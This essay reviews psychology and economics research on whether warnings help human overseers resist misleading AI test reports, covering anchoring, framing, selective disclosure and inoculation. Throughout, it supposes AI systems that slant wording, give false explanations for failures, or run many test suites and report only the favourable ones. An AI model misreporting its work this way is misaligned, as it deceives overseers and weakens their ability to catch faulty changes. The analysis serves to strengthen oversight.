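The finding that warnings increase adjustment from self-generated anchors came from 48 people at a Boston train station, and it did not replicate. *Forewarning Does Not Increase Adjustment From Self-Generated Anchors* (Smith and Norris, 2019) repeated the experiment with 207 students online, 195 students in a laboratory and 197 local residents. The warning asked people to adjust and explained anchoring with the example of an estate agent who starts from the price of the last house she assessed. It slightly increased adjustment from self-generated anchors in one sample, made no difference in another and decreased it in the third. It also had no detectable effect on adjustment from anchors that were supplied to participants.

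*Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects* (Röseler, Bögler and colleagues, 2024) reports three further replications with 657 participants in total. Anchoring was robust, but the replications found no evidence that warnings mattered for either kind of anchor. FORRT's public record of replications, *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, lists another failed attempt from 2021, in which the researchers concluded that they had evidence against an effect of forewarning.

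The explanation is also in doubt. Simmons and two co-authors found that people do try to adjust away from supplied numbers, but this is hard to detect because they are often unsure which direction to go. If so, supplied and self-generated anchors are not fundamentally different. More recently, in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues tested whether people with less time to adjust stay closer to the anchor, as they should if they normally stop too early. They could not confirm this in four studies with 898 participants. An overseer therefore has little reason to expect that a warning will remove the influence of the system's score of 92, or of her own first guess.

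### Withdrawn evidence

Suppose an AI blames the 12 failed tests on a network outage, and a later message withdraws that explanation. The overseer may remember the correction and still treat the failures as harmless. Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect*. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang tested warnings against it in *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010).

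The researchers warned people before they saw any misleading information. A general warning that facts aren't always checked properly before publication had little effect. A specific warning, which explained in detail how information can keep influencing people after it is withdrawn (the continued influence effect), reduced people's reliance on the withdrawn information but didn't eliminate it. In another experiment, combining the specific warning with a plausible alternative to the withdrawn explanation reduced the effect further but still didn't eliminate it.

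The alternative explanation probably helps because it replaces the withdrawn one. Until the overseer knows what else caused the failures, the outage is still the only explanation she has. A correction that said "the failures were not caused by the outage; the new code mishandles dates" would give her another, which a warning alone can't do.

### When it is reasonable to follow the wording

All of these studies treat the influence as an error to remove, but for wording, that assumption is open to dispute. Sher and McKenzie point out in *Framing Effects and Rationality* that a listener learns both from what a statement says and from the speaker's choice to put it that way. Two equivalent descriptions can therefore give the listener different information about the speaker's knowledge or opinions, which Sher and McKenzie call *information leakage*. In that case, it can be rational to respond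 to them differently.

In one of their experiments, participants rolled a die six times and described the result. When three rolls had come up black and three white, 83% of people whose die had only one black side chose to say how many were black, compared with 36% of those whose die had five black sides. People tended to mention whichever colour had turned up more than expected. Listeners also infer from the wording what has changed. People asked to pass "a half-empty cup" more often chose one that had started full, while those asked for "a half-full cup" more often chose one that had started empty. In another experiment, participants read that a research team was either excellent or incompetent. Those who read that it was excellent were more likely to describe it by its success rate, though the rate was the same in both cases, so a favourable frame can act as an implicit recommendation.

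Let C be a fact that matters to the decision, for example that a software change did better in its tests than such changes usually do. Suppose the speaker picks one of two frames, A or B, and is more likely to pick A when C is true than when it is false (P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C)). Then by Bayes' rule, C is more likely after the listener hears A than after she hears B (P(C | "A") > P(C | "B")).

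For example, suppose that half of all changes do better than usual. An honest system writes "97% passed" for 80% of those changes and 40% of the rest, and otherwise writes "3% failed". An overseer who reads "97% passed" should put the chance that the change is better than usual at 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.4), or 67%. If she reads "3% failed", she should put it at 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.6), or 25%. If a warning led her to ignore the wording, she would stay at 50% in both cases and lose useful evidence.

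Now suppose the system writes "97% passed" to win approval, whatever the quality of the change. The frame is then equally likely for good and bad changes, so it is not evidence of quality, and the overseer's confidence in the change should stay at 50%. If she keeps reading the frame as she would an honest system's, her confidence rises to 67% for every change. Sher and McKenzie's defence of framing therefore fails against an adversarial speaker, because it depends on the choice of frame varying with the facts. It fails for the same reason when a system always reports pass rates out of habit.

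People can choose frames strategically. In an experiment by Sher and McKenzie, participants asked to persuade someone to take the sure option in the disease problem were more likely to describe the programmes in terms of lives saved than participants asked to argue for the gamble. Speakers' wording reflected their preferences even when they weren't told to persuade anyone, as 81% of those who preferred the sure option described it by the lives it would save, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. A listener can learn something from a speaker's preference if they both want the same thing. But if an overseer already knows that an AI system is optimising for her approval, a frame that reveals this gives her no new information.

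The case is harder if half the reports come from the honest system and half from the one that always writes "97% passed". That phrase then appears in 90% of reports on better changes and 70% of reports on worse ones, so it is weaker evidence, and the overseer should raise her estimate only to 56%. But "3% failed" still comes only from the honest system, so she should still lower her estimate to 25%. The best response to a warning is therefore to discount favourable wording according to how common slanted reports are, and to read unfavourable wording as before.

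The warned participants in the audit experiment reacted similarly. They relied less on the evidence after the favourable description and hardly changed their reliance after the unfavourable one, so they ended up treating the two descriptions almost alike. That was appropriate in this experiment because the researchers, not an informed speaker, had decided who would read which description. Readers who did the same with a mixture of honest and slanted reports would lose some of the information in the honest ones.

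Sher and McKenzie consider the objection well supported for simple descriptions such as success and failure rates, but say they do not know how far it explains choices between risky options like those in the disease problem. It also does not excuse the students in Virginia, who knew their number was only an ID number, or people who keep using an explanation after learning that it is false.

### Which effects warnings reduce

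The warnings that worked all concerned errors people could correct with the information they already had. Someone told that a decision aid is correct in 8 cases out of 10 can work out that it is wrong in 2, and a warning about wording prompts them to do so. Asking people to justify a choice doesn't prompt this, which may be why LeBoeuf and Shafir found no benefit. A student who has seen an arbitrary ID number has no similar way to work out what she would have estimated without it. Withdrawn information falls in between. A detailed warning helps somewhat, and a replacement explanation helps more.

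That account is plausible, but the evidence that warnings fail against anchors is also stronger than the evidence that they reduce framing effects. Warnings about anchors failed with 408 students in Virginia and in later replications with 599 and 657 people. The large reductions in framing effects come from studies of 78 mock auditors and 69 conservatives. The early success with self-generated anchors also came from a small study, and it did not recur in a sample twelve times as large. The framing experiments have not been repeated on that scale, so their estimates of how much a warning helps are probably too high.

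These experiments also provide little evidence about whether warned people can tell useful information from misleading information. In the anchoring studies, for example, the number was never worth using, so a participant could have done well by ignoring it. But the numbers in a test report are sometimes the best evidence an overseer has.

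## Evidence that has been selected

An AI system can also run several *test suites* (batches of tests) and report only the ones that came out well. An overseer who reads "97% passed" can work out that 3% failed, but she can't work out the results of suites left out of the summary, and she may not know that they were run.

Economists have a well-known argument that hiding bad results shouldn't work. If the audience is suspicious enough and can check whatever it is shown, the sender ends up revealing everything.

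### Why a sceptical audience should learn everything

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, about sellers who know the quality of their goods better than buyers do. A buyer can reason that a seller with good news would have shared it, so a seller who says nothing must have bad news.

The same reasoning applies to test results. Suppose an overseer knows that an AI has run ten test suites on a software change, and that every number of favourable results from 0 to 10 is equally likely. The AI is trying to make her think the number is high. It can report the true number, with logs to prove it, or omit it, but it can't report a false one.

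If she assumes that a silent AI has the average number of favourable results, which is five, an AI with six or more does better by reporting them. Only AIs with zero to five then stay silent, and their average is 2.5. Once she realizes this, an AI with three, four or five also does better by reporting. Silence now means zero, one or two, with an average of one, so an AI with two also does better by reporting. The same then applies to an AI with one, so she can safely read silence as zero. Economists call this process *unravelling*. It also works when the AI can show some results and hide others. If she sees six favourable suites out of ten, she should assume the other four were unfavourable, because the AI would have shown a seventh if it had one.

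The argument assumes that the AI cannot forge results, that it has room to report all of them without effort or expense, and that the overseer knows it aims to get her approval. Good logs can guard against forgery. The argument also assumes that she knows how much evidence the AI has, and this is the assumption that most often fails in oversight.

Suppose half of all systems had no time to run the ten test suites, and the overseer can't tell which. Her best guess for an untested change is that it would have passed five. Silence could now mean that a change was never tested, so she can no longer assume that a silent system had the worst possible results. Systems with five or more passes report them, while those with four or fewer stay silent, as do the untested ones. Her best estimate for a system that reports nothing is then about 4.1 passes, which is too high for a change that failed all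 ten suites and slightly too low for one that was never tested.

The overseer also has to follow the reasoning, and many people don't. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory with a game in which a sender with private information could reveal it or keep quiet, and a receiver then had to act. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and on average their expectations were correct. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they had repeated feedback. Their actions matched the beliefs they stated, so they seem to have believed that silence was better news than it was.

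### People who knew they had heard one side

Those receivers may have needed a clearer reminder that something was missing. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave people a very clear one. They wrote short versions of six legal disputes for 137 students at San Jose State University. In one, a union representative sued a drugstore for false arrest after the manager had him handcuffed for talking to employees on the shop floor. His side argued that the store had suddenly changed a three-year-old practice to intimidate him. The store argued that its contract with the union allowed it to insist on meetings elsewhere.

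Some students read the arguments for both sides. The others read the background facts and, for four of the six cases, one side's arguments. All of them predicted how many of 20 jurors, who had read both sides, would favour the plaintiff. The researchers repeatedly told those who read one side that the jurors had seen more than they had, and that chance had decided which side they would read. Neither side's arguments added any facts to the background, so a reader could guess fairly well what the missing side would say.

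Students who had read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, while those who had read only the defendant's predicted 9.5. Both groups were predicting the votes of the same jurors, so the averages should have been about equal. The gap was largest when the two sides were evenly matched, which is also when a judge most needs to hear both.

One-sided readers were also more confident. When asked for a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number of votes, they gave ranges that averaged 10.4 votes wide, compared with 11.1 for people who had read both sides. Their predictions were no more accurate, and those based on the plaintiff's arguments were less accurate. Brenner and colleagues suggest that people feel confident when their information is consistent. If so, a summary that lists only favourable test results may make overseers confident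 because it is so consistent.

In a further experiment, 203 students watched videos of actors delivering the arguments in two of the cases, for nearly four minutes a side. The gap was 4.9 votes, compared with 3.6 when students read the arguments in the same two cases. Longer and livelier advocacy may have made it harder for students to allow for the side they had not heard, although the two experiments used different students.

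Asking students about the unseen arguments helped a great deal. Before predicting the votes in these two cases, half of a group of 149 Stanford students rated whether they expected the unseen side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. The gap was 2.7 votes among these students and 7.1 among the rest. On average, the students who were asked expected the unseen arguments to be only slightly weaker, so the main problem in the other experiments was probably that students hadn't thought about the other side at all.

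An overseer could ask herself a similar question about the results an AI left out, but she would have much less information to answer it with. The students could construct the drugstore's case from the facts in front of them, but she can't work out the result of an omitted test suite from the results of three others.

### People who knew how the evidence was chosen

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) removed this difficulty by telling people exactly how the evidence had been selected. In his experiments at the University of Bonn, a computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating their average. Each participant saw one of the numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as the guess. If there were fewer than three, it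 added others at random to make three.

Participants knew the rule and how many numbers there were, and they had to pass a test on the rule before starting. They could therefore work out roughly what was missing. For example, if someone had guessed "above", every hidden number had to be 50, 70 or 90, which is 70 on average. A control group saw the same numbers plus a stand-in for each hidden one, either 70 or 130, so it had the same information without having to infer it.

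In one round, participants who had guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110. These average 130, but two numbers were missing, and counting each as 70 gives the correct answer of 110. The control group's average estimate was 109.8. People who had to remember the missing numbers for themselves estimated 119.4 on average, about halfway between 110 and the 130 they would have reached by ignoring those numbers.

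People varied widely around this average. Enke scored neglect from 0, for someone who fully allowed for the hidden numbers, to 1, for someone who simply averaged the visible ones. Across three versions of the task, one of these extremes best described 60% of participants, and 87% of those who gave stable answers from round to round. Very few consistently made a partial correction, like that of the overseer who subtracts a few points from every score. This suggests that people usually either remember the missing evidence or forget about it.

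The calculation doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. When Enke asked directly what several numbers below 100 would average, and what several numbers above 100 would average, almost 80% of people answered correctly. In another version, the computer chose the visible numbers at random, so there was no bias to correct, but participants still had to allow for the numbers they couldn't see. They ignored the unseen numbers about as often as before.

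People also neglected the hidden numbers more when the visible numbers were harder to work with. In one pair of conditions, every hidden number was 70 whenever the first guess was "above", and both groups could recover the hidden numbers equally easily. One group might see 130 four times, while the other saw awkward numbers such as 150, 104, 148 and 114. The group with simple numbers scored between 0.25 and 0.29 lower on neglect. The group with awkward numbers worked for longer and still forgot the hidden numbers more often. An overseer who works hard to understand a dense technical summary may be especially likely to forget what it leaves out.

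The closest thing to a forewarning in these experiments was a hint to pay attention to the numbers that the computer didn't show. It appeared at the end of the instructions and again on the screen where participants gave their estimates. Average neglect was 0.50 without the hint and 0.30 with it, and the median fell from 0.50 to 0.10. This is a large benefit, and because the task had a correct answer, it is clearly a gain in accuracy, unlike many of the effects of warnings about wording.

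Feedback was less useful. Some participants made six practice estimates and were told the correct answers and what they would have earned, but they neglected the hidden numbers as much as people who had no practice. In the disclosure game, however, Jin and colleagues found a lack of scepticism only among people who did not get repeated feedback. Feedback may work better when it points clearly to one lesson, such as that silence usually means bad news. In Enke's task, someone who had guessed too high could easily put it down to chance. An overseer might never learn that a change she approved was faulty, and if she did, she might also put it down to chance.

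Investors face a more natural version of this problem. Fund companies advertise their better-performing funds, and *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements* (Koehler and Mercer, 2009) found that the median performance rank of advertised funds was between the 79th and 100th percentile. In an experiment, both novice investors and financial professionals treated advertised results as if nobody had selected them, unless the advertisement made the selection obvious. In another experiment, a simple cue about the full set of funds could correct the error when the company was large and well known. Koehler and Mercer conclude that people generally understand selection but tend to forget the set the evidence came from. Professional experience didn't prevent this error, so it would be unwise to assume that experience protects engineers who review AI-written code.

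A seller can also create more results to select from. *Persistence is futile*, a paper about investors who chase past performance, points out that fund managers start several new funds at a time. If they start enough funds, one is likely to do well by luck. An AI that can run tests with little effort has the same opportunity.

Selected evidence can mislead people even when nobody is trying to persuade them. In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) found strong selection neglect in an investment game where players could learn from the results of other people's investments. Players became overoptimistic, and the bias was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated. Sophisticated investors avoid more of the bad projects, so the results players see make the projects on offer look better.

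### Three favourable test suites

Enke's hint worked on people who already knew how many numbers there were and how the computer had chosen which to show. Overseers who read a warning above an AI's test report usually aren't told how many tests were run or how the AI chose which to report. A simple calculation shows how much these two facts matter.

Suppose that a test suite comes out favourable with probability 0.6 if a software change is safe and 0.4 if it isn't, and that each suite's result is independent of the others. Before reading anything, the overseer thinks the change has a 50% chance of being safe. The summary has room for three suites, and the AI shows three favourable ones whenever it has them. If it ran n suites and X of them came out favourable, then by Bayes' rule

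P(safe | three shown) = P(X ≥ 3 | safe) ÷ [P(X ≥ 3 | safe) + P(X ≥ 3 | unsafe)].

| Suites run | Chance of at least three favourable if safe | Chance if unsafe | Probability that the change is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 6.4% | 77% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 31.7% | 68% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 99.6% | 50.1% |

The summary is true and identical in every row, but its strength as evidence depends on how many suites the AI ran. If it ran only three, three favourable results are fairly good evidence that the change is safe, because an unsafe change would seldom produce them. If it ran twenty, almost any change would produce at least three favourable results, so the overseer learns almost nothing from the summary.

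She would learn far more from the full results. Each favourable suite multiplies the odds that the change is safe by 1.5, and each unfavourable one divides them by 1.5. If 12 of the 20 suites were favourable, the change has an 84% chance of being safe. If only the three in the summary were favourable, the chance is about 0.3%.

The overseer also needs to know how the AI decided which suites to report, not just how many it ran. Suppose the AI ran twenty suites but always reports the first three, whatever their results. Three favourable results then put the chance of safety at 77%, just as if it had run only three.

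She learns neither of these things from a warning that the AI may have left out unfavourable results. She can believe the warning completely and still not know whether to settle on 77%, 50.1% or something in between. She also doesn't learn the number of suites from being told why the AI might be selective, as when an adviser discloses a conflict of interest.

She could guess from experience how many suites the AI ran. If she thinks 3, 5 and 20 are equally likely, the right answer is 58%. This is lower than 65%, the average of the three figures in the table, because the summary is a clue to how many suites the AI ran. An AI that ran 20 almost always has three favourable results to show, while one that ran 3 seldom does. Seeing three favourable results therefore raises the chance that it ran 20 from a third to 61%. Few people would work this out while reviewing code, and the answer is only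 as reliable as her assumption about how many suites such systems run.

### The cost of assuming the worst

The overseer might decide she doesn't need these details. Following the logic of unravelling, she could assume that everything the AI hasn't shown her is bad, which would also give the AI a reason to show her more.

Assuming the worst works well if she knows how many suites the AI ran and the AI could have reported all of them. But it can be badly wrong if the summary only has room for three. If she were told that the AI ran twenty suites, she would assume that the other 17 results were unfavourable and put the chance of safety at 0.3%, when the correct figure is 50.1%. If she doesn't know how many it ran, she has no definite worst case to assume. Three hidden failures would cancel the three favourable results and return her estimate to 50%, and each further failure she imagines would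 lower it, so she could justify rejecting any change.

A more moderate sceptic would treat the three favourable suites as worthless and stay at 50%. Suppose she approves a change only if it has at least a 70% chance of being safe, and an honest AI with a small computing budget runs three suites on each of 1,000 changes, half of them safe, and reports every result. On average, 108 safe changes and 32 unsafe ones will get three favourable results. By her own standard she should approve these 140 changes, because 77% of them are safe, but she rejects them all if she treats the results as worthless.

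An overseer would be right to be equally sceptical of an AI that runs twenty suites on each change and picks out three good results. It would show her three favourable results for nearly all the safe changes and for about 498 of the 500 unsafe ones. If she took those results at face value, she would approve almost every change.

If half the reports come from each kind of AI and she can't tell them apart, a change with three favourable results has only a 53% chance of being safe. She should then reject every such report, which means turning away the honest AI's 108 safe changes. Even an overseer who reasons perfectly would have to do this, because the summaries don't contain the information needed to distinguish those changes from the rest.

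The overseer's suspicion doesn't help an honest AI prove that it has left nothing out, either. When she knows how many suites were run, unravelling works because an AI with more good results can show them. When she doesn't, an AI that ran only three suites can hand over all three logs, but those logs don't prove that there was no fourth. To rule out a fourth, she would need a record of every suite run on the change, kept by something other than the AI.

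## Warnings of persuasive intent and inoculation

Without such a record, an overseer who distrusts a report can still try to resist it. Psychologists have studied this kind of resistance since the early 1960s, usually by warning people that someone was about to argue against one of their opinions. These warnings are closer to the line above the test report than warnings about anchors are, because they concern a speaker who wants something from the listener.

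In *Forewarned and Forearmed* (2003), Wendy Wood and Jeffrey Quinn combined these experiments in two *meta-analyses*, which pool the results of many studies. Participants expected to receive, within 15 minutes, a message that contradicted their beliefs. Wood and Quinn expressed each result as d, the difference between the average attitudes of warned and unwarned people, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

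### Before and after the message

After receiving the message, warned people agreed with it less than unwarned people did (d = −0.38 across 17 studies). With an effect of this size, the average warned person agrees less than about 65% of unwarned people do. Telling people only that the speaker wanted to persuade them reduced agreement about as much (d = −0.45) as telling them only what the speaker would argue (d = −0.42).

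In seven studies, warned people still agreed with the message somewhat more than people who had received neither a warning nor a message (d = 0.21). The studies varied a great deal, and the 95% interval that allows for their differences runs from −0.15 to 0.61, so it is unclear how much a message usually persuades people who have been warned.

Before people received the message, warnings had the opposite effect. In 20 studies that measured attitudes at this stage, warned people moved towards the position they were about to hear (d = 0.37). They moved most when the experimenter described the speaker as an expert (d = 0.71, against −0.04 for a peer). However, only three studies used a peer, and the studies with experts also tended to concern factual questions and to describe the message as highly persuasive, so expertise may not be the whole cause.

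Wood and Quinn think people do this to protect their self-image, since someone who expects to lose an argument will feel less gullible if she has partly agreed beforehand. The shift almost disappeared when experimenters announced that the message was cancelled (0.08), and in two experiments, people who learned of the message but didn't expect to hear it didn't change their opinions significantly. Both results count against the simpler explanation that people treated an expert's opinion as evidence, because then the shift should have lasted after the cancellation and appeared even in people who didn't expect to hear the message.

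An overseer who is told that a far more capable system is about to argue for its own work is in much the same position as people waiting to hear from an expert. If an oversight scheme asks for her estimate before she reads the report, to keep it independent, the warning could already have tilted it towards approval. This early agreement probably matters less after she has read the report. In a 1965 experiment that measured attitudes before and after people read a message, warned people moved slightly towards the message in advance (0.24), but after reading it they agreed with it no more or less than unwarned people.

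### Arguing back

Warned people resist a message mainly by thinking of arguments against it, according to Wood and Quinn. Some of their best evidence comes from six experiments that varied how much the topic mattered to people. In four of these, students heard about a new university policy, such as compulsory final exams, that would start either soon or in several years. Across all six, warnings produced strong resistance when the topic mattered (−0.92) and none when it didn't (−0.01). One experiment showed the reverse pattern, and the largest effects came from two experiments with only 10 to 20 people per group.

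Resistance also disappeared when people had no chance to think. In three experiments, participants did an unrelated task between the warning and the message, and they agreed with the message slightly more than unwarned people did, though not significantly (0.20). In three others, participants wrote down their thoughts during that interval and resisted more than usual (−0.64), although the difference from the usual effect could be chance. A pause of 2 to 10 minutes after the warning also increased resistance, at least on topics people already cared about.

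A busy overseer may therefore get little from a warning that she reads just before turning to something else. Even with plenty of time, she needs to know enough to think of objections. The students knew what an exam would mean for them and could easily think of some. Someone reviewing code that she could not have written may care just as much about the outcome but have no objections to offer. The need for knowledge is an inference, because the distracted participants had the knowledge but lacked the opportunity to think, and Wood and Quinn did not compare people who knew more or less about the topic.

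Arguing back can protect a mistaken opinion as well as a correct one. Every message in these experiments contradicted what people believed, so resisting it meant keeping their existing view. Wood and Quinn found that the effect of a warning did not differ significantly between messages with strong and weak arguments. They had few studies to compare, but the result fits the exam experiment by Petty and colleagues, in which telling students to ignore the speaker did not help them distinguish strong arguments from weak ones. If an overseer already trusts a system, a favourable report gives her no reason to argue back.

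### Inoculation

In the 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire tried to help people resist persuasion by giving them counterarguments in advance. He compared this to vaccination, in which a weakened virus prepares the body for the real one. According to *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19*, inoculation usually combines a forewarning that someone may attack a person's view with a refutation of the arguments the attacker is likely to use. In one study of climate misinformation, researchers warned participants that some political actors try to mislead the public and gave them facts to answer the misleading claims before they saw those claims in full. This partly protected participants against the misinformation.

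A 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, reported in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), found that inoculation also protects people against arguments they have not practised on. This is encouraging for oversight, because nobody can write a rebuttal to an AI system's report before the system has produced it.

More recent inoculations teach people to recognise manipulation techniques instead of particular arguments. The best known is *Bad News*, a browser game that takes about 15 minutes. The player runs a fake news operation and tries to gain followers without losing credibility, using six techniques, including impersonation, emotional language and conspiracy theories. *Go Viral!* is a five-minute version about COVID-19 that uses three techniques. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues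 replaced the game with five short videos about manipulation techniques, which are easier to show to large numbers of people.

*Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 40 studies with 85,373 participants, found that these treatments made misleading content seem less credible (d = 0.35, a small to moderate effect) and made people less willing to share it (d = 0.23), at least in the short term. Rakoen Maertens and his co-authors found that playing *Bad News* reduced belief in false news for at least three months when they tested players repeatedly, but they could no longer detect the effect after two months without the repeated tests.

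### Separating better judgment from greater suspicion

These figures don't show whether people's discrimination improved or only their response bias changed. Signal detection theory measures the two separately. For an overseer, a *hit* is accepting a sound report, and a *false alarm* is accepting a misleading one. Her discrimination is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a percentage into a distance, in standard deviations, from the middle of a bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(80%) is 0.84. If she accepts sound and misleading reports equally often, d′ is zero. (The symbol is unrelated to the d that measures the size of an effect.)

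An overseer's response bias is c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]. *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) applies this formula to judgments of news. A higher c means that she needs more evidence before accepting any claim.

Suppose an overseer reads 50 sound reports and 50 misleading ones. Without a warning, she accepts 80% of the sound reports and 50% of the misleading ones. After a warning, those rates fall to 60% and 28%. The last row of the table shows the result if the warning had lowered her acceptance of misleading reports only.

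| | Sound reports accepted | Misleading reports accepted | d′ | c | Correct verdicts out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 40 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 0.84 | −0.42 | 65 |
| After the warning | 30 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 66 |
| If she had still accepted 80% of sound reports | 40 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 1.42 | −0.13 | 76 |

The warning reduced the overseer's acceptance of misleading reports by almost half, but it did not improve her ability to tell them from sound ones. In every hundred decisions, she avoided 11 bad approvals but rejected 10 more sound reports, so she made only one more correct decision.

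Whether that helps depends on how many reports are misleading. The same change in her behaviour would lower her accuracy from 77% to 61% if 10 of the 100 reports were misleading, but raise it from 53% to 71% if 90 were.

A single measure of strictness can still hide differences in how strictly a person judges different claims. Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, also distinguish *myside bias*, the tendency to accept information that agrees with one's views. An overseer with this bias could become stricter about reports that surprise her but remain lenient about those she expected. The forewarning experiments can't distinguish this selective strictness from general suspicion, because all their messages went against participants' views.

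### The dispute over inoculation games

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, applied signal detection to data from five earlier papers on the games *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*. Participants had rated news items on seven-point scales before and after playing. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham measured discrimination by treating each scale point as a possible cut-off, plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate, and calculating the *area under the curve* (AUC). The AUC is roughly the chance that someone rates a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination. Unlike d′, it doesn't assume that people's impressions of true and false items follow bell curves of equal width.

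In the largest study, 13,564 people rated the same five items before and after playing *Bad News*. Their AUC rose slightly, from 0.88 to 0.91 (d = 0.17), but their response bias changed more (d = 0.40). Modirrousta-Galian and Higham doubt that even the small gain in discrimination was real. The two true items concerned Brexit and Donald Trump's plan for a border wall, which most players had presumably heard about many times. Players rated these items 6.1 out of 7 for reliability before the game, and greater suspicion would probably have lowered those ratings little. The false items, such as a report that a pay dispute would delay *Game of Thrones*, were much more obscure.

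A later experiment randomly assigned 198 people to play *Bad News* or Tetris and used true items that were about as obscure as the false ones. The original analysis left out the true items and concluded that the game worked. When Modirrousta-Galian and Higham included them, the AUC of the *Bad News* players was 0.73 before the game and 0.75 afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The players had become more inclined to rate everything as unreliable, while the Tetris players had not changed significantly. With only three true items and 96 *Bad News* players, the experiment can't rule out a small improvement. But four research teams later repeated it with more true items and found that the game reduced belief in true tweets about as much as in false ones.

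The effect that Maertens and his co-authors tracked for three months also looks like suspicion. Averaged over the follow-up tests, the 58 *Bad News* players' AUC was 0.88, the same as before they played, but their response bias had increased substantially. *Go Viral!* did somewhat better in one study, where players' AUC rose from 0.86 to 0.89, though the control group's also rose, from 0.84 to 0.86.

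Researchers who develop inoculations replied with a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025). It reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discrimination without increasing response bias. An earlier meta-analysis of 42 studies, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, also counts against the idea that inoculation only makes people suspicious. Inoculated people found misinformation less credible (d = −0.36) but real information more credible (d = 0.20), whereas general suspicion would have lowered the credibility of both.

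However, all 33 experiments came from the researchers' own group, as Tom Stafford notes in a commentary, *Helping people spot misinformation*. If they share a flaw, adding more of them doesn't remove it. For example, he suggests that the false items might have had clear but unrealistic signs of being false, in which case training could improve people's scores without helping them with ordinary misinformation. Stafford says he does not know of any such flaw, and the new analysis made him more confident that inoculation works.

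A meta-analysis of similar size reached the opposite conclusion. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* analyzed individual data from 30,530 participants in 30 experiments. Inoculation and media literacy training made people more likely to call information false but did not improve their overall ability to tell true information from false. Paying people for correct answers did improve that ability, without making them more suspicious. If that applies to oversight, overseers may fail partly because they don't fully use what they know, though payment can't supply knowledge they lack.

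There is little doubt about inoculation's effect on belief in misinformation, but its effect on people's ability to tell true from false information remains unsettled. In mid-2025 Pfänder and Altay were still preparing an independent meta-analysis, and had tentatively concluded that it was not yet clear whether such treatments improve this ability or only make people more sceptical. They had already found, across 303 results from 67 papers, that people usually make slightly more errors by doubting true news than by believing false news, so extra scepticism would add to the more common error.

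The choice of test items probably explains some of the disagreement. People trained to notice emotional language will do well on a test where false items are emotional and true ones are dry, and worse on one where both are dry. A treatment can produce small gains without making people more suspicious in general. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, a treatment about accuracy made people slightly better at judging false statements that argued for delaying climate action, with an effect of 0.11, but did not noticeably change how they judged true statements on either side.

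Practice with feedback could teach people to recognise sound information as well as misleading information, but the results are also mixed. When researchers added feedback exercises to *Bad News* and a similar game, players' discernment improved, mainly because they recognised more of the true news. But Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke (2023), in *Effects of inductive learning and gamification on news veracity discernment*, gave people practice at sorting true and false headlines with feedback and found no reliable advantage over playing *Bad News* or having no training.

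### Judging claims without knowing the facts

In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that training people to recognise persuasion strategies helped most with unfamiliar subjects, which suggests that arguing back is not the only way to resist persuasion. They identified the strategies in 214,646 claims that fact-checkers had reviewed, and used the results to write a briefing on 13 groups of strategies, including appeals to authority, appeals to fear and hidden information. Participants read how common each strategy was and which tended to appear together, then practised identifying them in three claims. The full briefing also included a reminder that a persuasion strategy does not by itself make a claim false.

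The researchers randomly assigned 749 American adults to the full briefing, the information about strategies alone, the reminder alone, a separate prompt to consider whether claims are accurate, or no briefing. Each person then rated, from 1 to 7, the believability of 7 true claims and 13 false ones written by an AI. The main measure was the gap between a person's average ratings of true and false claims. The full briefing widened this gap by 0.23 points, which was not statistically significant. In a secondary analysis, the chance of rating a true claim above a false one rose from 76% to 80% with the full briefing.

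However, the briefing widened the gap by 0.42 points (95% interval 0.03 to 0.80) for claims about topics that people called unfamiliar, compared with 0.04 points for familiar ones. Belief in true claims was almost identical with and without the briefing, so people had not simply become more suspicious. Guo and colleagues suggest that people who lack the facts can judge a claim by how it is presented instead.

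This is the most promising result for an overseer who knows less than the system she supervises, but it is not strong. The interval nearly reaches zero, and people reported their familiarity after the briefing, so the briefing could have affected their answers. A smaller share of people finished the strategy briefings than the others (85% versus 92%), so those who finished may have been more motivated.

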